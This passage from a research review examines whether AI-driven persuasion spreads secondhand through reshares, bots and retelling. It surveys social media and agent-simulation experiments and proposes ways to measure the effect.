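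Opinions did not detectably change. The researchers measured disagreement on issues, dislike of the other party, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate and support for political violence, among other things. Participants also rated the accuracy of factual claims, and their ratings were much the same with or without reshares.

### What the null result can rule out

The result makes it unlikely that reshares were causing large, rapid changes in the average participant's politics. It is weaker evidence against small changes. Reported sample sizes range from 7,730 people (R Street Institute) to about 23,000 (Princeton SPIA). With 7,730 people in two equal groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Researchers can narrow that margin by adjusting for participants' earlier answers, but a change of half a percentage point,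 equivalent to over a million American adults, would still be hard to detect.

The participants were also unusual. Only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and participants with normal feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user.

Removing reshares left the political balance of the feed almost unchanged. In both groups, participants saw about 2.6 times as much from like-minded sources as from opposing ones. If a reshared argument for stricter gun laws disappears along with one against them, a reader's opinion may stay the same even though either post alone would have changed it. The experiment did not test what happens when users repeat a persuasive AI's case for one side, which would change the balance.

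Participants could also still learn what was in the reshares from friends, whose feeds were mostly unchanged. A friend who had read a reshared article could mention it in conversation or write a new post about it.

Removing content may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment from the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points higher than among those who stayed on the chronological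 feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though about three times as many people were in that part of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and that people keep following them after it is switched off. If the researchers had only tested switching it off, they might have concluded that it had no political influence. The comparison is imperfect because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who prefer a chronological feed may respond differently from others. The algorithm also changes much more than the number of reshares. Still, the Facebook experiment could have missed a lasting effect in the same way, because its participants had been seeing reshares for years before it began.

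One could also object that the Facebook experiment removed too little bad content to make a difference. If untrustworthy sources fall from 2.6% to 1.8% of a feed, someone who sees 1,000 posts sees 8 fewer from such sources. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested a bigger reduction in another part of the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. For several months, they showed people about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and again found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs.

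Most users had seen little of this content before the experiment, so the average effect of reducing it was bound to be small. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also found no effect among people who had been seeing a lot of it, which is harder to attribute to low exposure. A misinformation researcher writing in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) worries that technology companies will use the study to exonerate themselves. The experiment gives them some support on what a few months' reduction achieves, but it can't show how people formed their beliefs.

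Project leaders Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker say they don't know why changing feeds didn't change attitudes. They suggest that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people had plenty of other sources of information. Slow effects might show up in comparisons of heavy and light users. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reports no substantial relationship between how much Americans used social media and how well they told true claims from false ones. This is some evidence against a large cumulative effect, although heavy and light users differ in other ways that could hide one.

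The results also come from Facebook and Instagram during a presidential campaign that most Americans already had strong feelings about. People wrote nearly everything in those feeds. AI could increase the amount of misleading material that people pass on, or make it more convincing, and an experiment from 2020 can't show how readers would respond.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand studied links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. They multiplied the links' persuasiveness by their exposure and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Users' views on the new vaccines were probably less settled than their views on Donald Trump.

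The researchers asked a separate group to rate the 130 tested headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning, so that they could predict the effects of untested headlines. MIT Sloan reports that the quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect on people's intention to get vaccinated was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.

This explains why true stories could do so much damage. According to AAAS's *Studied on social media*, the most-viewed headline came from the *Chicago Tribune* and was about the doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Nothing in it was false, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article. Fact-checkers had no false claim to flag, so Facebook had no reason to limit its spread. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and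 colleagues showed that AI can also build a misleading case from accurate facts.

In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen says that unflagged content of this kind may have lowered vaccination intentions among Facebook users by 2.3 percentage points. Since its total effect was 46 times that of the flagged falsehoods, the falsehoods would have lowered intentions by only about 0.05 percentage points. She roughly estimates that 3 million more people might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged content. A fall of 2.3 percentage points among Allen's 233 million users would be about 5.4 million people, so she presumably assumed that some people who intended to get vaccinated would never have done so.

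The 2.3-point figure could be far too high. Survey participants are paid to read a headline and report their intentions soon afterwards, while somebody scrolling through Facebook may barely notice it. The experts Chen and colleagues consulted thought a YouTube advertisement would keep about 14% of its experimental effect. If that also held for Facebook headlines, which is only a guess, intentions would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points, equivalent to some 750,000 people. The 46-fold ratio would not change if true and false headlines lost the same proportion of their effect.

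Allen and colleagues did not measure the beliefs of the people who saw the links on Facebook. Their view counts also combined people who saw a link on a newspaper's own page with people who got it from a friend, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the influence was secondhand. It does show how the Facebook experiment on reshares could fail to detect a real secondhand effect. If unflagged vaccine stories lowered intentions by 2.3 percentage points in total and reshares accounted for half of that, removing reshares would change intentions by little more than 1 point, which a survey of several thousand people could easily miss.

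### AI messages among other people's posts

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested AI messages in a setting more like a social media feed than a private conversation (*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*). The study ran from October to December 2024 with 1,265 people in online groups of 10 to 28. Each person rated how much they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, and explained why. They then saw three responses to the same statement and could change their rating.

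In the control group, other participants wrote all three responses. In the treatment group, an AI wrote one of them. The researchers told the AI whether the statement was true and gave it access to more than 70,000 news articles. The AI wrote up to four sentences in the first person, using news sources and a style of argument that a model predicted the participant would like. Participants knew they might encounter a bot, but they weren't told which response came from one.

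Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on the five-point scale in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. The difference of 0.25 equals about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. This is the advantage of an AI message over another participant's message, since the control group had a third human response in place of the AI's. Some of the advantage probably came from better information, because the AI had the answer and a news archive while the participants were explaining their own guesses. The experiment had no unpersonalised AI for comparison, so it can't show whether tailoring the message helped.

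Proma and colleagues tested only an AI that argued for the truth. They warn that a malicious version could plausibly spread misinformation in the same way, which fits the evidence from conversation tests.

After seeing the responses, participants chose three people to follow into the next round. About 70% of the treatment group followed the AI at least once. But the control group followed the most accurate person available about as often, so the AI may have been no more attractive than a well-informed human.

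Proma and colleagues also report that the AI led people to follow more accurate humans. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (completely wrong), the people they followed scored an average of 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group. But the researchers left out the most accurate account each person followed, which was the AI in the treatment group and a human in the control group. Suppose someone in the control group follows three humans who score 1, 2 and 3. Dropping the most accurate one leaves an average of 2.5. If someone in the treatment group follows the AI and two of these humans picked at random, dropping the AI leaves a score of 2 on average. The gap is then half a point even though the AI had no effect on which humans anyone preferred. This may explain some or all of the reported gap of 0.46.

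The experiment did not measure any effect on people who received no AI messages. Everyone in the treatment group had their own AI, so none of them learned its arguments only from somebody else. A participant whom the AI convinced in one round might have written a better-informed response in the next, and other people might have learned from it. But those readers had also heard from an AI, and the results can't separate the two influences. The experiment does show that a few sentences from an unidentified AI, placed among ordinary people's comments, can change beliefs without any conversation.

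### Bots on Reddit

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on other people in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 posts and comments in 12 Reddit communities on subjects such as general advice. They gave most of the writers an award worth about a dollar, either from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself as a bot. A short message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the post had won a lottery. The rest received nothing.

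Anyone could see the award, but only its recipient could see the message and the sender. The researchers tracked what recipients wrote next and how other users reacted to it. If the awards had encouraged people to write more or better posts, a bot's influence could have spread to users it had never contacted.

No award made people write more overall, and recipients of the bot's lottery awards wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who got nothing. Their posts also became less positive. When the human-looking account praised people for moral integrity, their posts then attracted more votes, which was the only apparent benefit for other users. Recipients were also more likely to reply privately to the human-looking account than to the bot.

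Even these effects may be due to chance. Oda and colleagues compared nine groups on many measures and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Without a correction, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if there is no real effect. The researchers acknowledge that the positive effect on votes disappears under a stricter test. But the experiment could also easily have missed real effects, because activity on Reddit is erratic and many recipients may never have read the message.

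On secondhand AI influence, the experiment mainly shows how little an automated compliment achieves. The bot sent fixed messages of at most 100 characters, which contained no argument and nothing for people to repeat. The researchers also avoided political communities and did not measure anyone's beliefs.

### New claims and settled opinions

Readers seem more likely to change their minds about things they haven't already decided. Removing reshares changed what people knew about the news but not how they felt about the parties. X's algorithm shifted views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump, but had no detectable effect on which party people supported. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may move quickly, while political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change.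 Similarly, conversation tests had smaller effects on preferences between Harris and Trump than on views about a ballot proposal on psychedelic drugs.

Whether a belief concerns a fact or an opinion doesn't fully explain whether reshared content changes it. The Facebook experiments found no change in judgements of factual claims either, and by late 2020 many Americans' answers to factual questions about the election depended on their party. The statements that Proma and colleagues used were also about political subjects, including immigration, but each had an answer that participants could look up, and most probably never had.

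Differences in method could explain part of this pattern. Allen and colleagues and Proma and colleagues both showed people messages and asked about them immediately afterwards, which tends to produce larger effects than altering a busy feed for months. The X experiment is the best evidence that method isn't the whole explanation, because it altered real feeds and still changed some opinions. But only 1,206 of its participants were in the part that found these effects, so the experiment is worth repeating.

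If the pattern is real, AI content that people pass on will change beliefs most when the subject is new, such as a drug that regulators approved last week or a shooting whose suspect the police haven't named. Readers have few earlier beliefs to compare the content with, and fact-checkers may not have published anything yet. A reshared AI-written argument about abortion would probably have much less effect on people who have heard the debate for decades.

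Reshares made people better informed about current events in 2020 because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources. If AI-made falsehoods replaced much of that news, people could learn false things from reshares instead.

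## Estimating secondhand influence, and the experiments that could measure it

Nobody has yet measured secondhand AI influence from a conversation to the beliefs of people who hear about it. A simple formula can combine the parts researchers have measured and show how much the estimate depends on the parts they haven't. With the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 arguing for conspiracy theories, the secondhand effect would equal the direct effect if each extra post moved about 264 readers by one point.

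### The formula

Suppose a conversation with an AI has a direct effect of *d* points on the user's belief and raises their chance of posting about it by *q*. If an average of *n* people read each post, and it moves each of them by *e* points, the secondhand effect is *q* × *n* × *e*.

The secondhand effect is larger than the direct effect when *n* × *e*, the total change that one post produces among its readers, is greater than the break-even point, *d* / *q*. Researchers can estimate the break-even point without any information about readers by adding questions about posting to a conversation test.

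Some readers will share the post. If each reader brings in *m* further readers on average, and *m* is below 1, resharing multiplies the secondhand effect by 1/(1 − *m*), which doubles it when *m* is 0.5. If *m* were 1 or more, the post would keep spreading until it ran out of new people to reach.

In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, conversations in which Claude argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 23.2 points and the share of people who would post in its favour by 8.8 percentage points. A post would therefore reach the break-even point if it moved its readers by a total of about 264 points (23.2 / 0.088), which could be 26 readers by 10 points each or 2,640 readers by a tenth of a point each. If *m* were 0.5, half as many initial readers would be enough.

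The secondhand effect of one such conversation, without resharing, varies enormously with the audience and its response:

| Readers per post | Each reader moves 0.1 points | Each reader moves 1 point | Each reader moves 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 88 | 440 |

Only the three largest figures exceed the direct effect of 23.2 points. Earlier research gives a rough idea of which columns are realistic. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attentive readers by 6.1 points. If a post did as well, it would need 43 readers to match the direct effect, and many people could reach that many. But if the post kept 14% of that effect in a busy feed, as experts expected of a YouTube advertisement, it would need about 310 readers. If it kept only 1%, it would need about 4,300, which few people could count on reaching.

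The value of *q* is also uncertain. The rise of 8.8 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and its plausible range runs from about zero to 18. At 18, the break-even point would fall to about 130. At zero, there would be no extra posts, so no audience would be large enough to break even. The estimate is also based on what people said they would do. If they made only a fifth of the extra posts, the break-even point would rise to about 1,300.

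But counting only new posts leaves out the posts people decide not to write. After talking with Claude, the share who would post *against* the theory fell by 5.5 percentage points. If posts for and against the theory move readers equally far in opposite directions, this drop and the rise in the share who would post for it add up to 14.3 percentage points, and the break-even point falls to about 160.

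### Hidden benefits

Leaving out readers can also hide an AI's benefits. Costello and colleagues report each model's effect on belief after debunking, but their main text gives the effect on posting only as an average across all four models. The share of people who would post against their theory rose by 22.2 percentage points, and the table assumes the same increase for each model.

| Model and instruction | Change in belief towards the AI's side (*d*) | Rise in chance of posting for the AI's side (*q*) | Break-even point |
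|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, bunking | 23.2 | 0.088 | 264 |
| Grok 4, bunking | 20.9 | 0.085 | 246 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, bunking | 16.1 | 0.0405 | 398 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, debunking | 17.1 | 0.222 | 77 |
| Grok 4, debunking | 18.5 | 0.222 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, debunking | 25.3 | 0.222 | 114 |

In conversation, Claude shifted beliefs by 23.2 points when promoting conspiracy theories (bunking) and by 17.1 points when countering them (debunking). If every post also produced 100 points of change among its readers, posts would add 8.8 points to the effect of bunking and 22.2 to that of debunking, for totals of 32.0 and 39.3. Debunking has the larger total whenever a post produces more than about 46 points of change. A test that measured only the conversation would therefore overstate how far Claude's potential for harm exceeds its potential for good, and could be wrong about which is larger.

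This comparison assumes that posts on both sides are equally influential. If a post promoting a conspiracy theory shifted beliefs more than 2.5 times as much as a post rejecting one, debunking would lose its secondhand advantage. A claim that the moon landings were faked may well attract more attention than a statement that they happened. The experiment also had no control group, so general wariness about posting could have distorted both values of *q*.

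### What nobody has measured

Of the five quantities, researchers have measured only *d* well. For *q*, they have what people say they intend to do, and for the other three, they have figures from other kinds of content. No published experiment appears to have measured how many people read what users post after a persuasive AI conversation, how much those posts change readers' beliefs, or how many further readers they bring in.

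The formula works only if people with large audiences respond like everyone else, so measuring each average separately wouldn't be enough. Suppose one user in a hundred has 10,000 readers and the others have 50 each. The average audience is then about 150. But if the user with 10,000 readers is too careful to post about conspiracy theories, the average audience for the extra posts is only 50, and an estimate based on 150 would be about three times the true value.

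The formula also counts 264 people moving by one point as equal to one person moving by 264 points, even though nobody can move that far on a 100-point scale. Whether many small changes matter as much as a few large ones depends on the outcome. Many small changes could decide a close referendum, but might not lead anybody to refuse a vaccine.

The formula describes only the immediate effect of a single conversation. People may talk with an AI many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound its influence. Repetition could also change *q*, since someone might post about an idea only after several conversations about it.

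### Showing the posts to new readers

The cheapest way to measure *e* would be to show existing posts to new people. Costello and colleagues already have posts that 1,272 participants wrote before and after talking with an AI. For their main measure of each post's likely impact, they took its stance score, from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), subtracted 50, and multiplied the result by the writer's likelihood of sharing it. A post that scored 80 and had a 50% chance of being shared would count as 15.

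This is a reasonable measure of what people would contribute to public discussion, but a one-sided post might score 100 without persuading anyone.

The persuasion study by Röttger and colleagues offers a better model, because its readers rated their own agreement before and after reading. Researchers could randomly assign each reader a post that a participant wrote before talking with the AI, one written afterwards, or a paragraph on an unrelated topic. The difference between the first two groups would show what the conversation added to the post's influence. Researchers could give more weight to posts writers were more likely to share.

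Participants in the conspiracy experiments couldn't paste text into the chat, and they wrote the posts themselves, so this test would mostly measure the influence of retelling. Another group of readers could see the AI's original answer under a participant's name. Comparing the two groups would show how much less persuasive an argument becomes when a person rewrites it.

A moderately large study could detect an effect of one point. If readers' changes in belief had a standard deviation of 15 points (an assumed figure), researchers would need about 3,500 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a tenth of a point would take a hundred times as many. Researchers could therefore rule out large values of *e* this way, but not values as small as a tenth of a point, which would still add up to a large total for a post with 100,000 readers.

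Showing people posts that argue for conspiracy theories raises an ethical problem, which a corrective conversation before they leave the study might address. In the first of the original experiments, such a conversation after bunking lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points less confident in the theory than when they started.

To measure how friendship affects a post's influence, researchers could recruit pairs of friends, have one friend in each pair talk with the AI, and show the resulting post to both the other friend and a stranger. An experiment in which people read only strangers' posts could not measure this effect.

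### Chains of retelling

Researchers could study retelling over several steps by having one person talk with an AI and then describe the conversation to a second person, who would describe it to a third. Everyone would rate their belief before and after their turn. Other chains would start with someone who had a neutral chat.

Brinkmann and colleagues similarly compared randomly assigned groups with and without machine players in their game experiment, generation by generation. People who could learn directly from the machines scored about 405 points more than people in the same generation of the groups without machines. Three generations later, the gap was about 229 points. The comparison therefore measured how much of the machines' influence survived, and a study of beliefs could report its results in the same way.

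Running such chains online has become easier. *PsyNet*, the software behind *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), coordinates hundreds of people with AI agents. In that paper's experiments, a story went through planning, writing, review and revision, and the researchers varied whether a person or an AI did each step. Studies of persuasion could vary the chain in the same way, for example by having an AI help the second person write to the third.

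The researchers make everyone in a chain pass the message on. Chains can therefore show what happens to an argument when people repeat it, but not how often people would choose to repeat it, so they could help to estimate *e* but not *q*.

### Randomising whole groups

Estimating the whole secondhand effect at once requires groups of people who already talk to each other, such as sports clubs or university halls. Researchers would randomly choose some of the groups, then randomly choose half the members of each to talk with an AI. The other half might or might not hear about those conversations. In the remaining groups, nobody would talk with the AI.

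Suppose that average support for a policy afterwards, on a 100-point scale, is as follows (the figures are invented):

| Who | Average support |
|---|---|
| Members of groups where nobody talked with the AI | 40 |
| Members who didn't talk with the AI, in groups where others did | 42 |
| Members who talked with the AI | 52 |

The secondhand effect on people who didn't talk with the AI is 2 points. A standard analysis would compare members within the same groups and report an effect of 10 points, although people who talked with the AI ended up 12 points higher than they would have been if nobody had. (Part of the 12 points may itself be secondhand, since people who talked with the AI could also have discussed it with each other.)

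Researchers could also vary the share of each group that talks with the AI. If one member in ten is enough to shift the others' beliefs, a persuasive AI could influence many people who don't use it. If it takes half the group, the AI would need to be widely used before it had this effect.

The main drawback is that the experiment needs a large sample. Members of a club resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. In 300 groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 between members' views, 6,000 participants would provide only about as much information as 2,070 unrelated people. Control groups might also hear about the conversations from friends in other groups, which would blur the comparison. The Facebook voting experiments measured effects on friends without needing separate groups, but they had tens of millions of participants.

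### Data from platforms

Social media companies can count readers and reshares, which would give *n* and *m*, but they normally don't know which posts followed an AI conversation. Researchers could link posts to conversations by asking participants for permission to follow their accounts and randomly assigning them to a persuasive or a neutral AI chat. The difference in what the two groups posted would give a value of *q* based on behaviour instead of intentions. The platform could then count each post's readers, and an experiment with new readers could estimate how much the post changed their beliefs. Allen, Watts and Rand combined exposure and persuasiveness in much the same way for vaccine headlines.

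Such a study would miss private messages and in-person conversations, so researchers should also ask participants a week later whom they had told. The study would be easier to justify with accurate arguments than with false ones, because participants would actually publish their posts. Researchers may therefore learn how corrections spread before they learn how AI-generated falsehoods do.

### Simulations with AI agents

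AI agents can stand in for people in simulations that would be too expensive or harmful to run with human participants. The largest relevant simulation, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), covers 4,400 runs on networks of 18 to 42 agents. The researchers copied the pattern of connections between real Twitter accounts and told one or two agents to argue for a position on a policy. The other agents could post, comment, like or repost for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers measured every agent's stance on a scale from 0 to 1.

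When two agents argued for opposite sides, the others tended to move towards the side they had just seen more of. Over a whole run, direct exposure to the persuader arguing against the policy was associated with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32, depending on the model, compared with only 0.015 to 0.053 for exposure to that persuader's position through other agents. With one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single relayed exposure mattered about as much as a direct one. When only one agent was persuading, neither kind of exposure had a consistent association with changes in stance. The title therefore claims more for cascades than these results support, especially since the researchers didn't randomly assign what each agent saw.

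Agents also rarely announced that they had changed position, doing so in only 0.18% of their messages. If people behave similarly, counting posts that say "I used to think otherwise" would miss most of a persuader's influence.

Other simulations have followed persuasion along chains. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that tried to persuade another directly with one that went through a third. In one chain on factual questions, the intermediary cut the success rate from 54.2% to 19.6%. In one chain on opinions, the rate rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.5%. These are individual examples, but they suggest that an intermediary can weaken an argument or restate it in a form that suits the next listener.

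In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) asked AI agents whether voters should recall 32 Taiwanese officials. Ten real social media comments, mostly in favour of recall, moved the first agent's stance by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1. That agent passed its stance and reasons to a second, which passed its own to a third. The shift in the third agent's stance was 0.078, which is 54% smaller. When agents passed on only their stance and confidence, little of the influence remained.

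Only 4.9% of the first agent's written reasons repeated a claim from the comments, although the reasons became more negative in tone. Similarly, in the human chains about triclosan, facts disappeared faster than attitudes. But every agent in the Taiwanese study also had the full official evidence, and tended to move back towards its own assessment of that evidence. A person who hears about a recall from a colleague usually has no comparable evidence to check it against.

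Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that "LLM agents are not voters", and the experiments by Zhao and colleagues are a good reason to take this seriously. Adding an AI's written reasoning to its message raised the message's success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%, but adding random text of the same length raised it to 61.6%, and repeating the conclusion over and over raised it to 70.9%. Few people would find a political argument more convincing with random text added.

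The instructions that researchers give the agents can also produce the results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines 576 simulations of social behaviour. AI judges classified 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents towards an outcome, and AI models could identify the subject of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. The share of steering instructions is uncertain, because one judge flagged about 27% of all the instructions and another flagged 72%, and the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

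The paper's repeat experiments are more convincing. In one simulation of fake news, the researchers had told the agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should too. Removing that instruction lowered the share of agents who believed the story from 56% to 33%. In a simulated game of telephone, the original instructions told agents to pass the message on as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the message changed faster, and its decline was statistically indistinguishable from that in chains where agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible. Anyone who used the original simulation to predict how well an AI's argument would survive retelling would largely have been measuring how well the agents followed the instruction to be accurate.

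The newer studies may have similar problems. In the simulation of belief cascades, the researchers told each agent its current stance as part of its character description, then measured its stance again. *Lost Before Translation* passed messages along chains of 100 agents, each instructed to share "the important parts", which encourages them to leave something out.

Simulations are more useful when they build on human results. Brinkmann and colleagues followed their experiment with a computer model in which simulated learners could copy either the best performer or someone at random. In the model, machines spread a hard-to-discover strategy only if learners copied the best performer. Researchers could test whether something similar happens with political arguments by running human chains in which some listeners learn who has been accurate in the past and others don't.
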